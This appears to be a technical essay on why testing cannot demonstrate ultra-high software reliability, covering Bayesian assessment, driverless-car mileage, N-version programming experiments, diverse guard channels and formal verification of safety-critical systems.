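EDF's targets are modest compared with the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating the aviation target would take 3 billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a still harder case, a system allowed to fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the system only just met this target, testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. Running ten copies would reduce the wait to 114,000 years, and running 10,000 would reduce it to 114 years. Butler and Finelli point out that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies.

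They then asked whether reliability growth models could shorten the testing. Programmers test a program until it fails, correct the fault and test again. The intervals between failures usually get longer, and a growth model fits a curve to those intervals to predict the reliability of the latest version. If the prediction is right, nobody has to test that version from scratch.

Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over the first six recorded stages of correction. The logarithm of the probability fell roughly along a straight line:

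ln(failure probability) = 0.2358 − 1.415 × (number of the bug)

Each bug is therefore about four times as hard to find as the one before. For a program that processes ten inputs a second, the mission target is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input. On the fitted line, the 24th bug is the first with a failure rate below this target, so programmers must find and remove the first 23. The 23rd causes a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years at a tenth of a second per input. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug alone would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

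These figures assume, in the model's favor, that the straight line continues for another eleven powers of ten beyond the data and that no correction introduces a new fault. Bargmann's extrapolation from measured cracks to deeper ones was far smaller.

### Slow systems

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. The expected test time depends on how many inputs the system receives during a mission and how long each takes to test:

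expected test time = (time per test × inputs per mission) ÷ (allowed failure probability per mission)

If a system receives few inputs and each is quick to test, testers can compress a great deal of service into a short time. With the same mission target and a tenth of a second per test, the times are:

| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
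| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli think the table is too optimistic for most real systems. Testers can't choose how often a flight control system reads its sensors, slower systems usually do more work on each input, and checking the answer takes time. Growth models remain impractical too. For the program above, with one input a minute, finding the last bug that must be removed would take 42 years even with tests running a thousand times faster than real time.

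Reactor protection fits the exception quite well. If the plant needs a shutdown once a year, 30,000 simulated upsets represent 30,000 years of demands, and at a minute each they take three weeks. Because the program reads its sensors many times a second, treating a whole upset as one input assumes that nothing harmful builds up in its memory during the months between upsets. Under that assumption, testing can feasibly demonstrate a pfd of 10⁻⁴, ONR's limit for a single computer-based system, but it falls far short of demonstrating 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for a flight control system.

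### Evidence from before the tests

Assessors always have some evidence about a system besides its test results, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded in *Communications of the ACM* in 1993 that such evidence couldn't easily make up for the missing hours of failure-free testing.

Their argument uses Bayesian inference, in which an assessor starts with probabilities for the possible failure rates and updates them as test results come in. Suppose the assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. After t clean hours, the probability that the program survives another s hours is

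t / (t + s)

After a thousand hours of operation without failure, software has an even chance of running for another thousand without failure. The same proportion holds for longer periods, so an assessor would need to have seen a billion failure-free hours to give even odds of a billion more.

In the simplest version of the calculation, favourable prior evidence counts as extra failure-free hours added to t. A year of testing provides 8,760 hours, so to reach a billion, the prior evidence would have to supply the other 999,991,240. The tests would then contribute almost nothing, and the assessor must have been nearly certain before testing began.

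Such strong evidence would be hard to obtain. A careful development process is some evidence of reliability, but nobody has measured failure rates near 10⁻⁹ for enough programs to know which processes achieve them. An earlier program's excellent record would have to cover a billion hours, and the new program differs from the earlier one in ways that might matter. Arguments based on a second, different program or a mathematical proof are also uncertain, and even a one-in-a-million chance that the argument is wrong is a thousand times larger than 10⁻⁹.

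Prior evidence still helps a good deal at 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴, where tests can provide most of the evidence.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A full Bayesian calculation requires the assessor to give a probability for every possible range of pfd, and few people could justify so much detail. Salako and Zhao instead use conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011. The assessor states only one or two beliefs that the evidence supports. The calculation then uses the probability distribution that, among all those consistent with these beliefs, gives the least confidence in the claim.

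Take a reactor protection program simple enough that it might contain no faults at all. In Salako and Zhao's example, the assessor is 70% confident of this before testing, and wants to claim a pfd of 10⁻⁴. The remaining 30% could lie anywhere. In the worst case, all of it lies just above 10⁻⁴, because a program with that pfd breaks the claim but has the best chance of passing the tests. With θ for the 70% and b for the claimed pfd, Bayes' rule gives

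confidence after n clean tests = θ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

After 30,000 clean tests, this confidence is about 98%. The number of tests needed depends on the starting belief:

| Initial confidence that the program is fault-free | Clean tests for 95% confidence in 10⁻⁴ | Clean tests for 99% confidence in 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51,000 | 68,000 |
| 50% | 29,000 | 46,000 |
| 70% | 21,000 | 37,000 |
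| 90% | 7,500 | 24,000 |

An assessor who starts with a 50% belief that the software is perfect gets almost the same answer as the zero-failure rule gives. A more doubtful assessor needs more tests than the rule requires, so the rule isn't always conservative. The benefit of a more favourable starting belief is fairly small. After 100,000 failure-free tests, Salako and Zhao's assessor, who starts with a 70% belief in perfection, can claim with 99% confidence that the probability of failure is below 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ under the zero-failure rule.

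The chance of perfection matters much more for predictions over a long life. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the probability of surviving n demands as

P(survive n demands) = p₀ + (1 − p₀)(1 − q)ⁿ

where p₀ is the probability that the program is fault-free and q is its pfd if it isn't. The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first stays put. Suppose p₀ is 90% and q is 10⁻⁴. The chance of failure on the next demand is then 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁵. A program known to have a pfd of exactly 10⁻⁵ would have only a 37% chance of surviving 100,000 demands, whereas the possibly perfect program has a 90% chance.

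Rushby and colleagues think this explains how airliner software can be certified without a billion hours of testing. Careful development gives the certifiers high confidence that the software has no serious faults, and perhaps a thousand test flights give some protection in case the certifiers are wrong. These flights are far too few to cover the life of a whole fleet, but the certifiers need only be confident about the first few aircraft for the first six months. If those months pass without a failure, that record supports confidence in a larger fleet for the next six, and so on.

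The account is plausible, but it needs a value for p₀, and in 2014 the three researchers were still proposing ways to find one. They suggested asking certifiers how many of 100 programs that met a given standard would ever fail from a particular kind of fault, or counting programs in service that had never failed. The step-by-step approach also uses passengers' flights as evidence. It suits a product that enters service gradually and whose first failure would kill a limited number of people, but is much less attractive for a system whose first failure could kill a city's population.

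### Tests that all pass for the wrong reason

Salako and Zhao also let the assessor doubt that the tests are independent. The assessor gives a probability φ that failures tend to follow failures. For the possibly perfect protection program, confidence in the claim then can't rise above

θ / [θ + (1 − b)φ]

however many clean tests there are. With θ at 70% and φ at 5%, the ceiling is about 93%, so the assessor can never reach 95%. Reaching 99% requires φ to be below about 0.7%.

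The reliability that failure-free testing can demonstrate has a ceiling because, in the worst case, the tests all pass or all fail together, so a million passes provide no more evidence than one. This can happen in practice if the test generator never produces the inputs that cause failure, or if the oracle cannot detect a failure.

If the assessor rules out a pfd of zero, more failure-free tests can eventually reduce confidence. In another of Salako and Zhao's examples, such an assessor starts out 75% confident that the pfd is 10⁻⁵ or better. As failure-free tests accumulate, confidence that the pfd is 10⁻⁴ or better rises at first, then falls. Even a program with a pfd of 10⁻⁵ should fail about a hundred times in ten million tests, so a fault in the testing explains a clean record of that length better than a good program does.

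A few isolated failures can therefore leave an assessor eventually more confident than none would, because they rule out the possibility that the tests always give the same answer. But they also greatly increase the number of clean tests needed afterwards. The worst case here is extreme, and an assessor who knows the test equipment well could reasonably exclude it, for example by checking whether the equipment detects deliberately broken versions of the program. The early failures of EDF's strain detector happened to provide some reassurance of this kind, because they showed that the oracle could detect a missed alarm.

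### Driverless miles

The most famous use of the zero-failure rule outside the nuclear industry concerns cars. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so for 95% confidence the cars would need

3.00 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

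without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years. At the time this seemed to put a demonstration by road testing out of reach.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) reported in March that it was driving over 4 million miles a week, so the fleet must have passed 275 million early in July.

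Reaching the total doesn't settle the question about deaths. Human drivers at the old national rate would have caused about three over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would only just reach 95% confidence. The result also depends on what counts as a failure. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. The national rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so leaving this one out would bias the comparison in Waymo's favor. But the national rate also counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, so attributing all of it to Waymo seems unfair. The required distance rises to about 435 million miles if one death counts, and to about 580 million if two do.

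The mileage supports a much stronger conclusion about serious injuries, because they are more common. Waymo reports that its cars have 95% fewer crashes that seriously injure or kill someone than human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. The figures imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Allowing for chance, the true rate is very probably at least 85% below the human one. This evidence comes from the company, but *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers, also found fewer injury crashes per mile, with a reduction of 81% over about 50 million driverless miles.

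The four assumptions still apply. The IIHS study found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, so miles driven in one city are imperfect evidence of safety in another. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, whereas the national death rate covers every kind of road.

The software has changed as well. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that Waymo's cars had driven past closed ramps into construction sites. Each correction to the software produces a slightly different system, and the zero-failure rule, read strictly, would restart the count each time. That would be too strict for comparing average crash rates, since most updates probably make the cars better. Software changes are a more serious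 problem for claims about rare catastrophes, because a single new fault could cause one.

The whole fleet's experience is still small by aviation standards. At 25 miles an hour, 271.3 million miles is about 11 million hours. If no catastrophic failure occurred in that time, those hours would support a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would need about 360 years without such a failure to support a rate of 10⁻⁹.

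## Does redundancy protect against software faults?

The first Ariane 5 rocket carried two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's attitude and movement, with identical hardware and software. If the active unit failed, the flight computer would switch to the backup. About 37 seconds after the countdown ended, the backup failed when its software tried to fit a 64-bit number into 16 bits. The active unit failed for the same reason one 72-millisecond cycle later, and the rocket was lost.

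According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the number that overflowed depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, which built up much faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4, for which engineers had written the software. They had found seven variables that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large margin. The calculation aligned the unit before launch and had no use in flight, but it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because of an old Ariane 4 requirement.

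The specification told each unit to shut down its processor if it detected any error. That is sensible if a chip has burned out, because a working backup can take over. Here the rule shut down two units with working hardware. The flight computer then read the active unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up. The board criticised a culture of planning only for random hardware failures. In ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, it recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best estimate.

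Later cases follow the same pattern. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes an outage at NATS, which runs Britain's air traffic control. A hidden fault shut down the main flight server and then the backup, which ran the same software. The outage affected up to 1,900 flights. In 2020, all three primary flight control computers on an Airbus A330 failed at almost the same time as it touched down at Taipei. The crew lost the thrust reversers, ground spoilers and automatic brakes, and stopped about 30 feet from the end of the runway. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flights without a similar failure.

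Identical copies do help with some faults. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step and survived 82% of software-caused failures. Many of those failures depended on a temporary internal state that the other copy didn't share. A small difference in timing would not have helped Ariane, because its two units were measuring the same rocket and its velocity would still have been out of range.

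### N-version programming

Because identical programs share their faults, researchers in the late 1970s proposed N-version programming, in which N teams separately write programs from the same specification. The programs run on the same inputs and a voter takes the majority output, much as a reactor's protection system votes on the signals from its redundant channels.

If the versions fail independently, a majority vote makes failure much less likely. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million executions. The vote fails only if at least two fail together, with probability about 3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹². At one execution a second, the probability of failure in an hour is about 10⁻⁸. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) points out that without independence, this hourly probability could be anything from zero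 to about 10⁻².

Some advocates also expected savings. They thought each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and that testers could avoid building an oracle by running two versions against each other and treating agreement as proof of a correct answer. One advocate suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

Engineers were already using the method. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if the programs disagreed for too long. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. Both systems had a safe response to disagreement, so they only needed to detect an error, not work out which program was right.

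### Twenty-seven versions

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program from the same specification. The program determined whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. It checked up to 100 radar echoes against 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given radius, and produced 241 true-or-false results.

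The students worked separately and asked any questions by email. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which they had checked with particular care.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more versions failed together:

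| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

If the versions had failed independently at their observed rates, there would have been about 130 such inputs. The actual number was about 100 standard deviations higher, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the computers' limited precision. Several students, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle at the middle point is then 180 degrees, not zero. Neither mistake came from an ambiguity in the specification. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several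 faults with others.

Voting still helped a good deal. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one version and 0.00004 for three versions with a vote, which is nearly twenty times lower. If the versions had failed independently, the rate with voting would have been about 0.000001, more than thirty times lower again. These are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues note that some of the three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

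### The critics

The experiment annoyed advocates of N-version programming, above all Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and some of his former students. They objected that the programs were written as a class exercise without a proper development method, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. They also said that UCLA's own experiments had found hardly any identical faults.

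Knight and Leveson answered that their versions were more reliable than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, though they conceded that the comparison with one experiment might be unfair because its test cases may have been unusually hard. The UCLA study that supposedly contradicted them had counted identical faults but had never tested whether programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults are quite different. UCLA's specification was longer, at 64 pages, partly because it prescribed algorithms, which probably made the UCLA programs more alike.

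The best evidence in the dispute came from a separate NASA project, which produced 20 programs at four universities using a method close to UCLA's. One of the critics took part. These programs also failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, but voting among three of them cut the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002.

Critics have a stronger case when they object that Knight and Leveson counted a failure even when the versions all made different errors. An N-version system gives a wrong answer only if a majority of versions make the same error, and if all the errors differ, the voter can at least detect a problem. Knight and Leveson counted these cases because the system had not done its job. That is right for an aircraft that needs a control signal every fraction of a second, but the critics are right about the Gothenburg signals, which can turn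 red when the versions disagree.

All the experiments in the dispute used students and small programs, so neither side could say how professional teams would do on a large system. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee of NASA had already shown, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), that programs can fail together even if their programmers have nothing in common. They imagine all the programs that teams might write from a given specification. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the proportion of those programs that fail on it.

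Now choose two programs at random, without any contact between their teams. On a given input x, each fails with probability θ(x), and the two failures are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows which input will come next, so we have to average over all of them:

P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

Here p, the average of θ, is the probability that a single version fails. The second equality follows from the definition of variance. Since a variance can't be negative, two versions fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and more often unless every input is equally difficult.

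Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two versions independently fails on a hard input with probability 0.1 and never fails on the rest. One version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³, and both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the two versions' overall failure probabilities would give 10⁻⁶, which is a hundred times too low. Almost all of the true figure is the variance of the failure probability across inputs, 10⁻⁴ − 10⁻⁶ = 9.9 × 10⁻⁵.

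If one version has just failed, the input must be hard, so the other version's chance of failing on it is 0.1 rather than 0.001. Knight and Leveson's counts show the same effect. A version picked at random failed on 0.07% of all inputs, but on nearly 2% of the inputs where another version had failed.

How much a second version helps depends on how concentrated the difficulty is:

| Share of inputs that are hard | Chance of failing on a hard input | One version fails | Both versions fail |
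|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 0.01 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1% | 0.1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |

In the last row, every team makes the same mistake, so the second version adds no protection. A tester who measures only the reliability of individual versions can't tell the four rows apart.

Majority voting can even make failure more likely. If 60% of possible programs fail on some input, a vote among three fails on it with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ ≈ 0.65. This didn't happen in Knight and Leveson's experiment, because no more than 8 of their 27 versions failed on any one input. A vote among all 27 would have been correct on all one million test inputs, although few projects could afford that many versions.

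The model explains why failures coincide, but it can't be used to calculate how often they will in a real system, because estimating θ(x) would require commissioning a large number of programs. Engineers could instead test the finished pair directly, but Butler and Finelli show that this takes about as much testing as confirming the reliability of the whole system, because a voted system can't achieve a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ unless every pair of versions fails together less often than that.

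### Different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both teams draw from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). If one team must use method A and the other method B, perhaps with different programming languages and different ways of testing, each method has its own pattern of difficulty:

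P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. In the example above, suppose 1% of inputs are hard for each method, but none are hard for both. The two versions then never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. If half of each method's hard inputs are also hard for the other, both versions fail with probability 0.005 × 0.1² = 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is only twice as good as using one method for both.

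So it helps to choose methods with different weaknesses, if engineers know what those weaknesses are. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that engineers usually know, and warn that a second method can be so much worse than the first that using the first one twice would be better. Calculations from experimental data gave a positive correlation for Knight and Leveson's programs and a negative one for some rather contrived programs with deliberately planted errors, but no one could justify assuming a negative correlation in a real safety case.

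Some evidence suggests that simple measures help. Ashmore and colleagues describe a 2006 study of more than 36,000 programs submitted to a programming website, which found that versions written in different programming languages were more diverse. The study also found that a second version helped less as the versions became more reliable, so the benefit may be smaller for critical software, which is supposed to be very reliable already.

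Many projects once couldn't afford to write several versions of the same program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are again experimenting with many versions of one specification because language models have made programs much cheaper to produce. But by Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning, a hundred versions from one model would add little protection on the inputs that the model usually gets wrong.

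### A guard that may be perfect

A designer can pair a complex program, A, with a much simpler and strongly assured guard, B, that monitors the plant and can force a safe action by itself. In a reactor, A might estimate conditions throughout the core from dozens of readings, while B only compares pressure and temperature with fixed limits, and either can trip the reactor.

Program A is so complex that it almost certainly contains faults, so the most anyone can claim is a low probability of failure on demand (pfd). Program B may be simple enough to contain none, in which case it will never fail. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) used this difference to get round the problem of dependence.

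The system fails only if A and B fail on the same demand. B can fail only if it is imperfect, meaning that it has at least one fault that some demand could trigger. Therefore

P(A and B both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

The right-hand side is larger because it includes demands on which an imperfect B works correctly. If A's pfd is known, learning that B contains a fault somewhere doesn't change the chance that A will fail on the next demand. The two events are independent, and the probabilities multiply:

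P(A and B both fail) ≤ pfd of A × probability that B is imperfect

With a pfd of 10⁻³ for A and a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the pair's pfd is at most 10⁻⁵.

This differs from the multiplication that Eckhardt and Lee ruled out, in which "A fails" and "B fails" both depend on the demand, so a hard demand makes both more likely. Whether B is imperfect was settled when the programmers finished it, before any demand arrived, so the difficulty of a particular demand can't link B's imperfection to A's failure.

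In the worked example, suppose each version has a 0.1 probability of failing on the hard inputs because one team in ten makes a mistake that causes failure on all of them. The chance that a version is imperfect is then 0.1, so the bound is 10⁻³ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴. This is exactly right, whereas multiplying the pfds gives 10⁻⁶. If teams instead make various smaller mistakes, more versions are imperfect but each fails less often, so the bound becomes too pessimistic. The bound gives no credit to an imperfect guard, even if the guard's only fault would appear once in a million years.

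*Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, a later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, applies the same reasoning to a "quasi-perfect" guard, B, whose pfd is very small but not necessarily zero. If B probably has a pfd no higher than 10⁻⁸, the pair's pfd is at most 10⁻⁸ plus the product of A's pfd and the probability that B's pfd is higher than 10⁻⁸.

### How likely is perfection?

Someone still has to estimate the probability that channel B is imperfect. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood try to do this for one kind of failure, missed deadlines. Channel A is the full program, and its engineers measure how long its tasks take. Channel B runs only the critical tasks, using simpler hardware features and a fixed schedule, so its engineers can calculate a worst-case time for each task without running it.

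Burns and Littlewood list what could be wrong with the calculation: the model of the processor, the theory, the analysis tool, or the engineer using it. In 2007, for example, researchers found an error in a proof that others had published in 1994 about message delays on a network used in cars. Manufacturers had applied the analysis to at least 20 million vehicles, though the error wouldn't have made any message late because there was enough slack elsewhere. Even so, Burns and Littlewood think it is reasonable to put the probability that B is imperfect at 10⁻³, and perhaps 10⁻⁴. They combine this with test results for A to claim fewer than 10⁻⁷ timing failures per hour.

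They admit that the 10⁻³ figure is largely subjective. It is also hard to check, because a guard is either perfect or not, and nobody has built a thousand similar guards and counted the imperfect ones. The advantage of this approach is that an assessor can defend two modest numbers separately instead of guessing how two faulty programs might interact.

### Shared requirements and sensors

An assessor who knows both numbers can safely multiply them. In practice the assessor has only estimates, and one mistake could make both wrong.

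Suppose there is a 1% chance that both teams were given requirements that are wrong for a tenth of all demands. If the requirements are right, A's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 10⁻⁴ and B has a 10⁻³ chance of being imperfect. If they are wrong, A's pfd is 0.1 and B is certainly imperfect. Averaging over the two cases gives A a pfd of about 1.1 × 10⁻³ and B a 1.1% chance of being imperfect, and the product of these averages is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. But when the requirements are wrong, A and B fail on the same demands, so the true probability that both fail is about 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³, which is about 80 times the product.

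Burns and Littlewood avoid this by assuming that the deadlines are correct and by using two methods of timing analysis that share no assumptions. Assuming that the deadlines are correct is fair because a deadline is a single number that engineers can check. The same assumption would be much harder to defend for a requirement like "trip the reactor whenever the core is in danger".

Keeping software teams separate can make mistakes in requirements harder to catch. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because separating the teams would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that reveal many of these mistakes. Airbus did use diverse software on the A320, A330 and A340, although their certification didn't depend on it. Both companies used more than one type of processor.

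Sensors are another way to defeat the pair. If A and B read the same pressure transmitter and it sticks at a normal value, both programs will correctly calculate that nothing is wrong. Neither contains a fault, so the bound doesn't count this failure and the assessor has to add it:

P(system fails) ≤ (pfd of A × probability that B is imperfect) + P(shared equipment fails)

If the programs contribute 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ but the shared sensors fail on one demand in ten thousand, the bound is about 10⁻⁴ and the guard provides almost no benefit. Giving B its own temperature sensors would reduce the sensors' contribution. It might also give the two programs different hard inputs, but Littlewood and colleagues caution that different sensors alone don't justify claiming that the programs fail independently.

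## Can mathematical proof do for software what physics does for components?

Littlewood and Rushby's bound for a guard that may be perfect is useful only if someone has good reason to think the guard contains no faults. Tests alone can't provide that reason, because a fault may affect only inputs that nobody has tried. Formal verification, which is computer-checked mathematical proof that a model of a program satisfies a specification, covers every input. Fracture mechanics similarly lets engineers reason about cracks in steel that no laboratory has tested.

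### A proof for a small trip function

Suppose a reactor should trip when at least two of four pressure readings exceed 160 bar. The readings a, b, c and d reach the program as whole numbers of tenths of a bar, from 0 to 65,535, so the limit is 1,600. The specification is

trip ⇔ (number of readings above 1,600) ≥ 2

The symbol ⇔ means "if and only if". The safety property is only half of the specification. It requires the program to trip the reactor if at least two of the four readings exceed the limit. A program that always tripped the reactor would satisfy that half, so the specification must also forbid a trip when fewer than two readings exceed the limit.

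The program counts the high readings:

1. Set count to 0.
2. If a > 1,600, add 1 to count.
3. If b > 1,600, add 1 to count.
4. If c > 1,600, add 1 to count.
5. If d > 1,600, add 1 to count.
6. Trip if count is at least 2, and otherwise don't.

The proof shows that after each of the first five steps, count equals the number of readings checked so far that exceed the limit. This is true after step 1, because the program has checked no readings and count is 0. It stays true after each of the next four steps, because both numbers rise by one if the next reading exceeds the limit and neither changes if it doesn't. So after step 5, count is the number of readings among all four that exceed the limit, and step 6 trips the reactor exactly when the specification requires it.

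Four such readings have as many possible combinations as two 32-bit inputs, far too many to test, but the proof covers them all in a paragraph. A fifth sensor would multiply the combinations by 65,536 but add only one step to the proof.

Suppose the programmer wrote step 5 by copying step 4 and forgot to change c to d. In most simulated upsets all four readings rise together, so count reaches 4 and the program passes. But if sensors b and c are stuck at a low value, only a and d rise, count stops at 1 and the reactor doesn't trip. The proof fails at step 5 because the program never checks d. A careful tester could also find this fault with 16 tests, one for each combination of high and low readings. Those tests would probably miss a program that mishandled only the reading 1,610, like the one with the wrong table entry, but no valid proof exists for that program either.

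For larger programs, engineers write the harder intermediate statements, automatic solvers fill in much of the routine reasoning, and a proof checker confirms every step.

### What engineers still take on trust

The proof concerns a mathematical description of the program. To conclude that a real reactor will trip, an engineer must also trust several things outside the proof:

| Assumption | How it could be false for the trip function |
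|---|---|
| The specification is right | The limit should have been 155 bar, or the trip comes ten seconds late, which the specification allows because it doesn't mention time |
| The readings reflect the plant | A broken sensor transmits 0, which the program treats as low pressure |
| The compiler is correct | It translates a comparison wrongly, so the processor runs a different program |
| The hardware follows its model | A cosmic ray changes a bit of count, or another device overwrites it |
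| The proof checker is correct | It accepts a step that doesn't follow |

The best-known list of this kind is for seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the program that controls all the others on a computer. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof leaves out about 340 lines of low-level assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of kernel startup code. It also assumes that the hardware works as described and that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. On some processors, the developers no longer have to trust the compiler, because an automatic tool proves that the machine code matches the C code. They consider an error in the proof checker much less likely than a false assumption elsewhere, because checking a proof is easy for a computer and a separate small program can repeat the check.

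People can also misuse a sound method. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a chapter on safety standards, gives the example of a student intern who misunderstands the proof tool and wrongly thinks something has passed. In another, the team changes the design after the proof and builds something nobody has verified.

A model can be too coarse as well. In Sandia's example of two alarm sensors with a shared counter, the fault appeared because one sensor could interrupt the other between reading the counter and writing to it. If an engineer had modelled the update as a single step, the model checker would have found that the count always reaches 20. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) reports that such gaps are common. In ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of computers, several simultaneous operations carry out what the protocol treats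 as a single step, so a proof about the protocol can miss faults in how those operations interact.

### How verified software has fared

The developers of the seL4 kernel finished their first proof in 2009. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a study of American military software, puts the kernel at 10,000 lines of C and the proof at 200,000 lines, which has since grown to more than a million. The kernel took about two person-years to design and write, and the proof about twenty, including work on new tools.

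Student projects and a version for another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before the developers began serious work on its proof. The proof exposed another 144. Many were simple mistakes, such as typing errors, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

CompCert, the verified C compiler, has had the hardest independent test. The researchers who tested compilers with random programs spent about six years of processor time on it. They found only a handful of errors, all in the front end, which reads the source code and was still unverified. According to the National Academies, nobody has found an error in the verified parts.

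Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several computers. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that one read from the network always returned a whole request, and crashed when it got part of one |
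| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption at the wrong moment could make the tools accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications and tests | 2 | A specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

The researchers searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols, which are hard to get right. They also reviewed known bugs in mature unverified systems and found many protocol mistakes among them. So the proofs seem to have worked where they applied, though three prototypes are a small sample.

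The bugs were also concentrated in a few hundred lines of code where verified and unverified parts met. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a set of tests for that code alone, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs. A proof can therefore make testing more efficient by letting testers focus on its assumptions.

CompCert is now part of the software for some reactor protection systems. Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, describe how the French company Framatome turns an engineer's diagram into machine code:

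1. The engineer connects ready-made blocks, such as adders and comparators, on a diagram.
2. A code generator translates the diagram into C.
3. A separate program, which shares no code with the generator, checks that the C contains exactly the same blocks and connections, and that each block runs after the ones that supply its inputs.
4. CompCert translates the C into machine code.

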